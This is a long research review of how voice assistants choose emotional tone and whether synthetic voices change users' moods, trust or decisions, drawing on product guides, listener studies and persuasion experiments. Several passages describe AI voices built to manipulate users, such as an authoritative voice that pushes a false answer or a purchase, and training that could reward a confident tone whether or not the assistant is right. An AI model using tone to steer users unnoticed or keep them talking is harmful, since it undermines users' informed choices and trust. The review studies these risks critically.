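The two accounts lead to different predictions about voice assistants. If listeners simply imitate the tone they hear, the same recording should affect them equally whether they think it comes from a person or a machine. If they interpret the tone instead, its effect should depend on who they think is speaking and what they think the speaker knows. Few users would take an assistant's bright voice as a sign that it likes them, but they might take it as a sign that the news is good. On this account, the tone of an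 assistant that sounds cheerful about everything should soon stop affecting users, because they can't learn anything from it. An assistant that sounds relieved only when it reads out a particular test result could affect them a good deal, because they would treat the relief as information about the result.

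## How do voice assistants choose their tone, and do listeners hear emotion in it?

An assistant might sound relieved about a test result because a developer asked for a warm tone, because the user sounded worried, or because raters preferred that tone during training. The user would hear the same relief in each case, so identifying the cause requires knowing how the assistant produces speech.

### Two designs

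OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the original ChatGPT Voice as a chain of three models. One transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a text-to-speech model, or synthesiser, read it aloud. In this design, the language model works from a transcript, which leaves out the user's tone of voice. The language model can influence how the reply sounds only through its words and punctuation, or through a label such as "happy" if the synthesiser accepts one.

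*EmoSay* (Adewale, Ubur and colleagues, 2026) describes a synthesiser that accepts such labels. The user types a text and picks an emotion, which the system converts into a set of numbers learned from recordings of acted emotional speech. Those numbers shift the pitch, energy and length of the sounds. The system then calculates how much energy the speech should have at each frequency over time, and a final model turns that into audio. A developer could give this kind of synthesiser the appointment sentence twice, with different labels, and get the same words in two tones.

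A speech-to-speech model takes in and produces audio directly, so words and tone come out together. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode worked this way but had to wait for the user to stop talking. GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, can listen while it speaks. It chooses many times a second whether to talk, wait, interrupt or make a listening sound such as "mhmm".

The newest products partly combine the two designs. GPT-Live passes harder questions to a text model and speaks the result. For example, the text model might find that the appointment has moved to Thursday, and GPT-Live then generates the wording and tone of the reply.

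Developers can set the tone at several points, some of which work differently in the two designs.

| Where tone is set | Language model with a separate synthesiser | Speech-to-speech model |
|---|---|---|
| Default voice | The developer picks one of the synthesiser's voices | The developer picks one of the model's voices |
| Written style instruction | Changes the tone if it goes to a synthesiser that accepts it, but only the words if it goes to the language model | Can change words and tone together |
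| Reference recording | The synthesiser imitates the recorded voice | The model speaks in a voice made from the recording |
| The user's detected emotion | Needs a separate emotion detector, or a guess from the transcript | The model can respond to the sound of the user's voice |
| Filter applied afterwards | Software alters the finished audio | Software alters the finished audio |

### What the leading products let developers control

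OpenAI offers the most detailed controls. Developers first choose a built-in voice, make one from a recording or describe one in words, according to OpenAI's guide *Prompting GPT-Live*. They then write instructions about personality and delivery. The guide's starter template describes a calm, friendly assistant that speaks warmly and is "not overly cheerful". If the user is frustrated, the assistant should briefly acknowledge the frustration and move on to the next helpful step.

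Some of the sample instructions are much more specific about emotion. One is for an encouraging fitness coach that makes roughly eight to twelve small listening sounds in half a minute and responds more warmly when users notice their own improvement. Another is for a giggle that builds into helpless laughter while the user is still telling a funny story.

OpenAI's *Realtime 2.0 Prompting Guide* covers a separate family of voice models and comes with a guide to an earlier member of that family, gpt-realtime-1.5. In a demonstration of the earlier model, a single reply starts very happy, turns sad halfway through and ends very angry. The model also has a speed setting, which is the simplest kind of filter because it only changes how fast the finished audio plays. A company could add a subtler filter, such as DAVID, to any assistant's output.

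According to Google's *Live API capabilities guide*, developers using Gemini 3.8 Live select a voice by name and can turn on "affective dialog", which lets Gemini adapt its style to the user's expression and tone. Google also sells separate speech-generation models, and Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* advertises that developers can direct the models' intonation and pace. In Microsoft's Voice Live service, developers can choose a separate synthetic voice and set its "temperature", which in generative models usually controls how random the output is.

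xAI takes a different approach with its Grok voice agent, although that is also a speech-to-speech system. According to xAI's *Prompting Guide*, the written prompt controls what the agent says, not how the voice sounds. Developers should leave out instructions about speaking rate or emotion, or rewrite them as rules about wording. The guide's own examples still ask for a "calm, helpful tone", which on xAI's account should mainly produce calm words.

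### Four origins of an emotional tone

There is plenty of evidence that designers choose emotional tones. Both the companies that build the models and the developers who use them influence the tone, and the guides help developers choose it. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) presents control over tone, pace and style as one of the model's main strengths. Companies explain less about why they want a particular tone. As an exception, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-realtime* argues that models need human intonation and emotion to make conversation enjoyable and "encourage continuous conversation with users". That could mean avoiding awkward breaks or keeping people talking for longer.

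Users can also choose the tone. ChatGPT offers nine voices, and Android Authority's *Gemini Live's native audio model helps it speak more like a human* (2025) reports that Gemini Live users can adjust its speed, tone and accent. Someone who has asked for a cheerful voice knows why it sounds cheerful, but they have not agreed to every use of it, such as the assistant sounding more cheerful whenever it suggests a purchase.

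Adapting to the user's mood is a documented feature, but the documentation that is public gives little idea of how assistants do it. Google describes affective dialog in one sentence and does not specify whether Gemini should answer a sad user in a sad, soothing or cheerful voice. These could have opposite effects on the user. OpenAI's instruction about frustrated users is clearer, but it is only a template, which developers can rewrite. A model may also adapt without being instructed to, because it has learned from conversations in which people respond to each other's tone.

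The remaining possibility is that training rewards a tone nobody specified. Suppose a company asks people to compare pairs of spoken replies and trains the model towards the ones they prefer. If the words are equally good and people prefer the brighter voice 55% of the time, training will tend to make the voice brighter. The same could happen if the company rewarded the model for longer conversations and bright voices kept people talking.

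Listeners do seem to prefer voices that sound happy. In *Attractive synthetic voices* (2025), Bruder, Breda and Larrouy-Maestri asked 75 people in the United States to rate how attractive human and synthetic voices were and how much they would like to interact with the speaker. On both questions, voices that sounded happy to them scored higher than voices that sounded neutral, and voices that sounded sad or angry scored lower. However, the analysis used the emotion each listener heard rather than the one the clip was meant to express, so some people may have called a voice happy because they liked it.

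OpenAI also collects ratings that could have this effect. To measure "pleasantness and the flow of conversation", it had evaluators hold matched conversations of five to ten minutes with GPT-Live and Advanced Voice Mode. They strongly preferred GPT-Live. OpenAI does not state that it trained the model on these ratings, but even if a company used ratings only to decide which version to release, it would be selecting for whatever tone raters liked.

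OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes the training data only as public, licensed and human-generated material, and does not explain how training rewarded tone. The preference and the ratings are both real, but no public evidence shows that they have made a commercial assistant more cheerful than its designers intended. Finding out would require access to the company's training goals and data.

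### How well listeners recognise synthetic emotion

Voice assistants can change users' emotions through tone only if synthetic voices can express emotion. *When Machines Speak with Feeling* (Fan and Liu, 2025) tested whether they can, using 38 listeners in China and 20 neutral Mandarin sentences, such as "The package will arrive today." Two trained speakers recorded the sentences in happy, sad, angry, fearful and neutral voices, and the synthesiser Seed-TTS produced its own versions. Listeners heard a random selection of clips and chose one of the five labels for each.

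Listeners identified the intended emotion in 79.82% of the human recordings and 72.65% of the synthetic ones, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Fear was the hardest to identify in both, at 69% for human speakers and 61% for the synthesiser. The gap was widest for sadness, which listeners identified in 82% of human recordings and 70% of synthetic ones. They rated the emotions as equally intense in both kinds of recording, but found the human ones much more natural, at about 5.5 out of 7 compared with 4. Clips with more jitter and shimmer, the tiny irregularities in pitch and loudness of a real voice, tended to sound more natural.

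Fan and Liu varied the punctuation and added interjections to make the synthesiser sound emotional. If some of those interjections were audible in the clips, listeners could have recognised the emotion partly from the words.

Synthetic voices did worse in the experiment by Bruder and colleagues. Listeners heard eight voices, half of them synthetic, read "Kids are talking by the door" in four emotional styles. Choosing from four answers, they correctly classified 67% of the human clips and 51.8% of the synthetic ones. The comparison was not quite fair, because the commercial synthesisers did not offer the same emotions the actors performed. For one company's voices, for example, the researchers had to use "tired" instead of "sad". They generated the clips in December 2022, and Seed-TTS dates from 2024, so current assistants probably express emotion better than either study suggests.

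Listeners often mistook even those old synthetic voices for human. When Bruder's team asked them to sort the clips into human and synthetic, they correctly identified only 55% of the synthetic ones, compared with 86% of the human ones. Angry synthetic voices were the hardest to spot, perhaps because people still expect machines to sound unemotional.

Both experiments used emotions that were meant to be obvious, whereas DAVID's changes were much slighter and listeners mostly mislabelled them. The two studies therefore show that a synthesiser can sound recognisably happy or sad, but they don't measure how small a change must be for listeners to miss it.

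Earlier work that Bruder and colleagues review also suggests that people respond to a voice differently when they are talking to it than when they are only listening. In a 2022 study, people who conversed with an Alexa chatbot noticed when its voice was more expressive, but didn't like it any better or find the conversation more engaging. The expressiveness did affect the judgements of people who only listened to the conversations. Ratings of isolated clips may therefore exaggerate how much tone matters to someone using an assistant for a task, such as rearranging an appointment.

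### Whether expressive AI voices are more appealing

The preprint *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?* (Chen, Pell and Jiang, 2025) compared human speakers with AI clones of their voices. Forty native Chinese speakers used 16 scales to rate 320 recordings of factual statements spoken in a confident or doubtful tone. Human voices scored higher on most scales, including emotional richness and trustworthiness.

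The researchers then used a statistical method to group scales whose ratings rose and fell together. One group, which they call social appeal, included attractiveness and pleasantness. Another, vocal expressiveness, included speed, loudness, dominance and confidence. More expressive human voices were also more appealing, but expressiveness and appeal were unrelated among AI voices. Chen and colleagues conclude that listeners treat AI speakers as outsiders and give less weight to their expressiveness.

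This is weaker evidence about emotion than it sounds, because a voice could score high on "expressiveness" by being loud, fast and self-assured, without sounding happy or sad. The clones may also have reproduced lively speech less well than flat speech, so listeners may have disliked the sound rather than the idea of a machine. On individual scales, the pattern was often the reverse. AI voices that sounded more confident also seemed friendlier and more natural, and these links were stronger than for human voices. The same listeners gave both sets of ratings, so some of this may reflect a general liking for certain clips. Still, if people trust a confident voice more, training on their ratings could reward an assistant for sounding confident whether or not it is right.

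In a second study with 53 people, Fan and Liu separated the sound of a voice from listeners' beliefs about whether it was human or AI. They told one group that all the speakers were human and the other that all were AI, although both groups heard a mixture. Each participant heard four short messages, one in each of four voices (angry, happy, neutral and sad), in situations such as a request for a donation or feedback on a project.

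People who thought the speaker was human rated their trust 1.16 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also said they were about 15 points more likely, out of 100, to follow the speaker's advice, and were more willing to donate. Tone had smaller effects. People trusted angry voices less than happy or neutral ones, but tone didn't significantly affect whether they would follow advice.

The label may not matter more than tone, because the study was better suited to testing the label. Each person heard each emotion only once, and the emotions came with different situations. Angry speakers criticised a project or asked for money, for example, while sad ones announced a change of schedule or gave personal advice. Participants also judged the speaker, not their own mood. Still, the label's effect fits the idea that listeners interpret a voice according to who they think is speaking. People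 who open an assistant on their phones know that it is a machine, but someone who rings a restaurant and reaches a voice agent may not, and may trust its warm tone as they would a person's.

### Why words and tone are hard to separate

In *Emotion prompting*, LAION, a non-profit that publishes open AI datasets and models, tested how much of the emotion in a synthetic voice comes from instructions and how much from the script. The team generated 1,631 clips with a voice-acting model, mostly by combining six emotions, 20 styles of instruction and three highly emotional scripts per emotion. One of the 20 styles was an instruction to speak in a neutral, even tone. Other AI models then scored how strongly each clip expressed the intended emotion.

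Clips with the neutral instruction already scored high, which LAION attributes to the scripts. The best of the other instructions added 0.89 points for fear, 0.50 for sadness, 0.29 for anger and 0.24 for joy.

| Emotion | Score with the neutral instruction | Score with the best instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 3.09 | 3.38 |
| Fear | 1.95 | 2.84 |
| Sadness | 1.87 | 2.36 |

The instructions made almost no difference for disgust, and the neutral instruction worked best for surprise. Even for anger, six of the 19 emotional instructions did worse than asking for a neutral voice. The gains from the best instructions are probably overstated, because LAION chose those instructions after seeing the scores.

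LAION concludes that most of the emotion comes from the text. This is plausible, but the experiment had no unemotional scripts for comparison, so it can't show how much of the score came from the text. The AI judges may also have reacted to furious words rather than a furious voice, and no human listeners checked their scores. Instructions might matter more for an appointment reminder, which contains much less emotion than these scripts.

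Scores also varied by chance. Two clips with the same frightening script and the same neutral instruction scored 3.92 and 2.39 for fear, a larger difference than the average gain from the best instruction. So one unusually cheerful reply from an assistant is weak evidence that anyone intended it to sound cheerful or that training made it more cheerful.

LAION's results suggest that even a separate synthesiser may take its tone from the words it reads. In a speech-to-speech model, an instruction about tone may also change the words. OpenAI's sample instruction for faster speech also tells the model not to modify the content of its response. A developer who asks for a warmer voice may get "Good news, I've found you a slot on Thursday at ten!" instead of the plain appointment sentence. If users then feel better, the words may be responsible. Listening sounds and laughter are even harder to classify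 because they are partly words and partly tone.

The same problem affects safety tests. In one set of difficult cases involving emotional reliance on AI, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 and its predecessor 0.88, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI describes transcribing users' recordings, generating the model's response and evaluating it for safety, but does not mention scoring how the response sounded. An automatic test that judges only the words would pass a reply with sensible words even if the voice was pleading. Testers also probed the model for emotional reliance and manipulation, and they may have listened for tone.

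A company that compares a "warm" assistant with a "neutral" one therefore usually measures the combined effect of words and tone. To isolate tone, it would have to generate the same script in both voices or run one recording through a filter. In a live conversation, this works only until the user answers. Users who hear different versions may reply differently, and the assistant's next words would then differ too.

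## Do synthetic voices change how users feel or what they decide?

The most substantial evidence on how voice assistants affect users comes from a four-week trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which compared an expressive version of ChatGPT with a more neutral one. The two versions differed in both words and tone, so the trial provides only indirect evidence about the effect of tone.

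### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly gave each person one of three versions: text only, a voice with a professional manner, or an "engaging" voice instructed to be more responsive and expressive. Some people chose their own topics. Others received a daily prompt that was either personal, such as what they were most grateful for, or impersonal, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

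The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as distress at being without it) and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences. For the same amount of time spent, people who had used either voice had slightly better scores at the end than people who had typed. The table gives the differences after four weeks, apparently in points on each scale, adjusted for age, gender, type of conversation, daily use and each person's earlier score. The last column is the difference between the other two.

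| Outcome and scale | Neutral voice minus text | Engaging voice minus text | Engaging minus neutral voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Problematic use (1 to 5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.01 |

The comparison between the two voices comes closest to a test of tone, and the differences are tiny. The largest, 0.04 points of emotional dependence, is about 0.05 standard deviations. However, the earlier scores for dependence and problematic use date from the end of the first week, because people had to use the chatbot before they could depend on it. Adjusting for those scores would hide part of any effect the voices had in that week.

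The voices also led people to talk for longer, an average of 5.56 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one, compared with 4.35 with text. Speech is slower than reading, which may explain part of the gap between text and voice, but not the 36-second daily difference between the two voices.

That extra time matters because people who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their earlier scores. If longer use makes people lonely, an engaging voice could make them lonelier by keeping them talking. The figures in the table would not show this because they hold time constant. But the researchers did not assign people to talk for longer, so people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have turned to the chatbot more.

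Among heavy users, the advantages of voice over text shrank, and those using the neutral voice socialised less and showed more problematic use than those using text. Fang and colleagues suggest that the neutral version's lack of support may be the cause. By their automatic scoring, 29% of its messages were empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging version. Those scores are based on what the assistant said, so they can't show whether its flatter tone did any harm.

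Software that detects emotion in speech rated the engaging voice as happier than the neutral one, and other software rated its words as more positive. People also made more small talk with the engaging version and asked the neutral one for advice more often. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that instructing a model to sound engaging makes it hard to separate tone from content, and they call for experiments that isolate the sound of the voice.

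However, the trial gives a rough idea of how much tone could matter over a month. If expressive words and an expressive tone together made almost no difference to loneliness, tone alone probably made little difference either, unless the two had opposite effects. Tone could still have affected mood. Loneliness changes slowly, and a user could feel more cheerful for ten minutes after every conversation without becoming less lonely.

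What users said also showed little sign of emotional contagion. They disclosed more information and thoughts to the engaging voice than to the neutral one, but they expressed feelings about equally to both and used at least as many emotional words with the neutral voice. People who reported that they resonated with the chatbot's emotions were slightly less lonely at the end. This would be consistent with contagion helping, but people who empathise readily may differ from others in many other ways.

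The trial had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly in all conditions over the four weeks, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain the drop.

The researchers randomly gave people who used speech either Ember, which sounds like a man, or Sol, which sounds like a woman. People given a voice of the opposite gender to their own scored higher on loneliness (by 0.17 points) and dependence (by 0.16 points). These differences are larger than any in the table, but they come from a long list of exploratory comparisons, some of which would probably look significant by chance.

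### Political calls in male and female voices

A larger experiment tested whether a voice's apparent gender affects how persuasive it is. In May and June 2025, the political scientist Ethan Busby and colleagues at Brigham Young University and Purdue University had AI callers phone about 4,300 US adults and try to change their minds about government spending. They published the paper in PNAS in 2026.

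The science journalist Eric Dolan (2026) describes the experiment's design in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*. Participants first answered three questions about spending on national defence and three about aid to the poor, such as whether it does more harm or good. The researchers then randomly assigned them a topic and a male or female voice, spreading men, women and supporters of each party evenly across the conditions.

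The Russian newspaper Век reports in *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026) that the calls lasted two to three minutes. The language model GPT-4o wrote the replies, and one of 14 synthetic voices with various accents read them aloud. The AI asked for the participant's position and then argued for the opposite one. Participants knew beforehand that they would be talking to an AI, although the caller did not say it was one.

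On average, people's views moved towards the position the AI argued for, and how far they moved did not differ significantly between male and female voices. With about 2,150 people per voice gender, an experiment like this can reliably detect a difference of about 0.09 standard deviations, so neither gender probably had more than a slight advantage overall. People changed their minds more about defence than about aid to the poor, and women tended to change theirs more than men did.

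The overall result may hide a difference in particular cases. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the team's own summary of the experiment, reports "important penalties" for female voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes. Век calls the penalty small and says it comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis that needs further testing. This second description is probably safer to rely on.

The team describes this experiment as a study of vocal prosody, by which they mean the pitch, tone and speed that make a speaker sound male or female. They did not compare happier and sadder versions of the same voice, so the results are not evidence that emotional tone doesn't matter. And they measured opinions about spending, not feelings, so a caller with a soothing voice might have left people calmer without changing what they thought about the defence budget.

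GPT-4o had the same instructions whichever voice read its replies, so the voice could affect the arguments only through what the listener said back. To study tone, researchers could keep this setup, give each voice a bright and a dull version, and ask people how they felt after the call.

The calls also show that an AI can change people's minds whatever gender its voice suggests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI restricted to human speed and human-length messages. The researchers attribute the AI's usual advantage to producing more information faster. So if users change their minds after talking to an assistant, that is weak evidence that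 its tone influenced them.

### Familiar and humanlike voices

Other features of a voice, such as how closely it resembles the listener's own, do seem to affect trust and decisions. A June 2026 press release from the University of Cincinnati's *UC research* describes work by the marketing researcher Kimberly Hyun on timbre, or voice quality.

Hyun's team used software to measure timbre in more than 7,000 pitches from 14 seasons of *Shark Tank*, a television programme in which entrepreneurs ask investors for money. Entrepreneurs did better when they sounded more like the investors. The team also analysed more than 2,000 campaigns on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Campaigns with a voice close to the average for their target audience raised hundreds of dollars more per contributor, a surprisingly large gain. In four further experiments, people who listened to advertisements were more trusting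 of speakers who sounded similar or familiar.

The television and crowdfunding results are correlations. People who sound alike may also share a gender or come from the same region, and investors might favour someone for those reasons. The experiments are better evidence that the voice itself matters, but they tested how similarity of timbre affects trust in a speaker, not how emotional tone affects mood.

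The finding matters for assistants because a company could make an assistant's timbre more like each user's. Goupil and colleagues' experiment on altered self-voice suggests that a voice must seem to be the listener's own before its emotion directly affects the listener. In Hyun's results, a similar voice was enough to affect trust. An assistant that sounded a little like its user might therefore gain trust without directly affecting the user's mood.

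Earlier research found similar preferences for synthetic voices, but, as with posture, they didn't always affect behaviour. *The State of Speech in HCI* (2018), a review of speech technology research, describes experiments in which people preferred synthetic voices whose personality matched their own. It also describes a 2010 study by Evans and Kortum of an automated medical phone line, in which the voice's personality didn't affect how much callers disclosed about themselves.

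A humanlike voice may also make people less cautious. The University of Kansas' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* reports its researchers' finding that people enjoyed voice assistants more when the assistants sounded human. People who enjoyed an assistant more also tended to see less of a security risk and be less inclined to stop using it.

Enjoyment is closer to a feeling than trust is, so this finding is more relevant to mood than Hyun's. But the evidence that enjoyment reduces worry about security is weaker than the evidence that a humanlike voice increases enjoyment, because researchers can control how humanlike a voice is but not how much people enjoy it. Worrying about security may instead make people enjoy an assistant less, in which case a more enjoyable voice would not reassure them. "Humanlike" also covers far more than emotion, including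 clear pronunciation and natural pauses, so a voice can sound perfectly natural and still be emotionally neutral.

### An authoritative voice in Mandarin

The largest reported effects of synthetic tone on decisions come from *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers studied dark patterns, designs that lead people into choices that serve a company rather than themselves. They created female Mandarin voices in five manipulative styles: authoritative, overly friendly, emotional, urgent and hesitant. After checking the recordings with 24 people, they tested them on 36 others in two situations. One tested whether the voice could influence what people bought or returned, and the other tested whether it could get them to accept a false answer to a question.

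The authoritative voice increased the share of people choosing the option it was meant to promote from 22.7% to 77.3% for questions, and from 2.9% to 61.7% for shopping. The researchers describe the second change as an increase of 2,027.6%. That figure is so high mainly because the starting share was so small, but a rise of 59 percentage points is still very large. On the scale used for the other experiments, the two results correspond to a *d* of roughly 1.4 and 2.2, compared with about 0.3 for the effect of a deliberate smile on people's feelings.

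The size of these effects is very uncertain because the study had only 36 participants, and the figures are the most striking examples from many combinations of voice, intensity and situation. The effects may also have a simpler explanation than manipulated feelings. If the promoted option sounded more authoritative than the alternatives, listeners may have taken the emphasis as a hint that it was the right answer, which is often a sensible inference in everyday speech. They may have been especially likely to make this inference in an experiment, where they had little at stake and may have wondered which answer the researchers wanted.

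Zhang and colleagues report that the manipulations often worked without users consciously detecting them. But users' perceptions of the tone, intonation and timbre helped to explain how strongly the voices affected them, so they probably heard the authority in the voice without suspecting its purpose.

Friendly and emotional voices were often most effective at moderate intensity, and exaggerated urgency could provoke resistance. This supports the idea that people discount a tone once it becomes obvious. The effects also depended on the situation, with people preferring authoritative voices for answers to questions and more emotional ones for shopping.

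The study measured choices, intentions and trust rather than feelings, so it is better evidence that synthetic tone can influence decisions than that it can change moods. Researchers would need to repeat it with far more people before anyone relied on the figures. They would also need to test other languages, since pitch distinguishes words in Mandarin and listeners may pay attention to it differently.

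### An agent that 28 of 30 people preferred

Developers often want an assistant to respond to the user's emotions, and users seem to like this. In Jeong, Na and colleagues' *Reading the Mood Behind Words* (2026), 30 students in South Korea talked to a humanlike character in virtual reality, speaking 12 scripted sentences in a happy, sad or angry voice. In one version, software identified the emotion in the student's voice and passed it to the language model with the transcript. In the other, the model received only the transcript. Afterwards, 28 of the 30 students said they would rather use the emotion-aware version in future.

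The character's voice was the same in both versions, though the study's title might suggest that its tone made the difference. The prosody in question was the user's. Information about the user's emotion changed the character's words, for example by adding sympathetic phrases. The experiment therefore measured how much students valued an appropriate reply, not whether a different tone of voice would have affected them.

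Preferring an assistant is also different from being in a better mood because of it. A user who has had bad news may prefer an assistant that acknowledges it, even if talking about the news makes them sadder. Another user may be cheered by a relentlessly jolly assistant but find it too irritating to use again. Such judgements can diverge, as they did in the students' ratings. They thought the emotion-aware version was more useful, but rated the other version as more attractive and more interesting.

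Jeong and colleagues measured feelings separately from preference. The students reported feeling more positive after using the emotion-aware version, which matched their preference for it, and the difference was highly significant. But the students were acting out emotions rather than having them. They also tried both versions, and the researchers say that being able to compare them may have made the students more aware of what the experiment was about. Some of the reported improvement may therefore reflect their opinion of the character. Any real improvement came from the words rather than the tone of voice.

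The software behind this result correctly identified 92% of happy sentences and 95% of sad ones, but only 19% of angry ones, so an angry user would often have received a reply meant for someone in another mood. The students' strong preference despite these errors suggests that people may forgive an assistant that misreads some of their emotions, at least when they are only pretending to feel them.

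Even studies that vary an assistant's emotional speech often measure whether it is suitable rather than how it affects the listener. In the evaluation of *Sympatheia* (2026), an assistant that adapts its speech to the user's emotion, twenty people listened to a user's question, saw a label for that user's emotion and rated how well the replies of seven systems suited that emotion. They were judging replies to someone else, so their ratings could show whether a reply seemed right for a sad user but not whether hearing it made any sad user feel better.

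### The missing experiment

A direct test would give users the same words from the same synthetic voice in different emotional tones, measure how the users themselves felt, and check what they had noticed. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have done all three. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because every estimate of how an assistant's tone affects mood must rely on other kinds of study.

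In *Beyond Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 49 people carry out tasks such as planning a trip with three assistants: one warm and competent, one flat and unemotional, and one irritated and inconsistent. People rated their mood and stress after each conversation, and the ratings differed strongly between the assistants.

The researchers made the assistants differ in almost every way because they wanted to find out whether a user's voice reveals a good or bad experience. The warm assistant answered without added delay, in clear audio, and corrected its mistakes. The irritated one waited nine seconds, spoke through noise and dropouts, and was unhelpful when something went wrong. Most people would be in a worse mood after that, even if the voice had been pleasant. The experiment shows that an assistant can affect a user's mood within one conversation, but not how much of the effect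 came from tone.

Other studies controlled the voice more closely but didn't measure listeners' feelings or decisions. In *A barrier or a booster?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how listeners recognised emotion in human speech and in AI clones, and tested whether knowing the speaker made a difference. They recorded accuracy, reaction times and heart rate, but used the heart data to study mental effort. A listener's heart rate may change because they are working hard to judge whether a cloned voice is sad, even if they don't feel sad themselves.

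In *Advancing User-Voice Interaction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people listened to emotional voice clips and recorded spoken replies. Software classified most replies to angry, sad or frightened clips as neutral in tone. If people automatically copied the emotion they heard, more of those replies should have sounded negative. But the researchers had encouraged participants to comfort the speaker, which gave them a good reason to sound calm whatever they felt. The clips also described alarming events, such as finding a dead body in the woods, so any effect of the voice would have been hard to separate from the effect of the story.

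Neumann and Strack, who used readings, and Costa and colleagues, who staged debates, avoided some of these problems by asking listeners about their own feelings. However, neither team used a synthetic voice.

The technology for a direct test already exists. *Is a joke funnier if it is told by a man?* describes a preregistered study in which 966 people rated 12 jokes told by AI-generated voices. The researchers converted recordings of women into men's voices and recordings of men into women's, which changed the apparent gender but kept the timing and intonation the same. In the missing experiment, researchers would keep the apparent speaker the same and change the delivery. They could make the recordings of the appointment sentence with a current synthesiser in an afternoon, but recruiting enough people to detect a small effect would take much longer.

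Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, report a field experiment on the voices that firms give to persuasive chatbots. They argue that firms should match the voice to the social situation rather than look for one that people generally prefer. A firm could use the same method to compare two tones of one voice. To learn whether the tone had changed customers' moods, it would have to ask them how they felt as well as record what they bought. A company may already have done this without publishing the results.

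## What would prove that a voice changed a mood unnoticed?

The hardest part of the missing experiment is showing that users did not notice the tone, because researchers have to establish that another person was unaware of something.

### Asking people afterwards

Researchers usually ask participants at the end whether they noticed anything odd about the voice, but the answer depends on more than whether they noticed. A participant may hear a brighter tone in the second minute and forget it by the twentieth, or think it too trivial to mention. Others may say yes because the question implies there was something to notice.

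People also differ in how sure they want to be before they say they noticed a change. In Xu, Tachibana and colleagues' *Unconscious and Distinctive Control of Vocal Pitch and Timbre* (2020), 40 students in Japan spoke vowels while software altered the voice in their headphones. The researchers later played them pairs of recordings from the session and asked what had changed. Of the 40 students, 24 reported no change when the pitch and resonances were 25 cents higher, and 34 reported none when they were 25 cents lower. Nobody reported a change when both recordings were unaltered. The students therefore seem to have reported only changes they were fairly sure of, and some who answered "none" might have done better than chance if they had been made to guess.

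Even when the students could not report the alteration, they tended to shift their speech in the opposite direction. Goupil and colleagues used the same kind of correction as a sign of detection. So a person's hearing can evidently register a change that they deny noticing when asked.

### Forced choices and d′

In a forced-choice test, listeners must answer even when they're unsure. They might hear the appointment sentence twice, once in the assistant's usual voice and once brightened, and have to pick the brightened one. Someone who can't hear the difference will be right about half the time.

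Alternatively, they hear one clip at a time and have to call it altered or unaltered. Some people say "altered" much more readily than others, so researchers calculate a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"), which allows for this:

d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of altered clips that a listener calls altered, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered clips that they call altered. The function *z* converts each rate into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes about 0.5 and 31% becomes about −0.5. The listener's d′ is *z* of the hit rate minus *z* of the false-alarm rate. A listener with a hit rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 31% therefore has a d′ of about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the listener can't tell altered clips from unaltered ones.

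| Hypothetical listener | Altered clips called "altered" | Unaltered clips called "altered" | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 31% | 7% | 1.0 |
| Neutral | 69% | 31% | 1.0 |
| Bold | 93% | 69% | 1.0 |

All three listeners hear the difference equally well, and each would be right about 76% of the time when choosing between two clips. But the cautious listener leaves more than two thirds of the alterations unreported, and would probably tell an interviewer that the voice had sounded normal.

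A forced-choice test needs many trials to identify someone who hears the change only slightly better than chance. Yaron, Zeevi and colleagues (2023), in *Progressing, not regressing*, calculated how many trials give a 90% chance of identifying someone who does better than chance. It takes 23 trials if the person is right 80% of the time, 213 if they are right 60% of the time, and 866 if they are right 55% of the time. At eight seconds a trial, 866 trials would take nearly two hours.

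The test also makes the change easier to notice than it would be in conversation, because listeners know there is a change to find and hear the two versions seconds apart. If they still do no better than chance over enough trials, the change is inaudible for practical purposes. If they do well, that doesn't show that anyone would notice the change while rearranging an appointment. Researchers still have to ask users, preferably soon after the conversation, whether they noticed it or suspected a purpose.

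### Why leaving out the people who noticed is not enough

If some participants noticed the brighter voice, researchers can exclude them and check whether the voice still affected everyone else. This works only if the awareness measure identifies nearly all the participants who noticed.

Suppose 100 users hear the bright version. Fifty notice the brightness and feel 10 points better on a 100-point scale, while the other 50 notice nothing and feel no different. An interviewer then identifies only 30 of the users who noticed. The remaining 70 seem unaware, and their mood has risen by an average of almost 3 points, but all of that gain comes from the 20 who noticed and were missed by the interviewer.

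The psychologist David Shanks described this problem in general terms in *Regressive research* (2016). He simulated 200 people whose awareness and response both depended on a single underlying quantity, with some random error added to each. In this model, a group with no awareness at all would show no response. The average response was 101, and it was still 64 among the simulated people who scored zero or below on the awareness test, although the model contained no unconscious influence.

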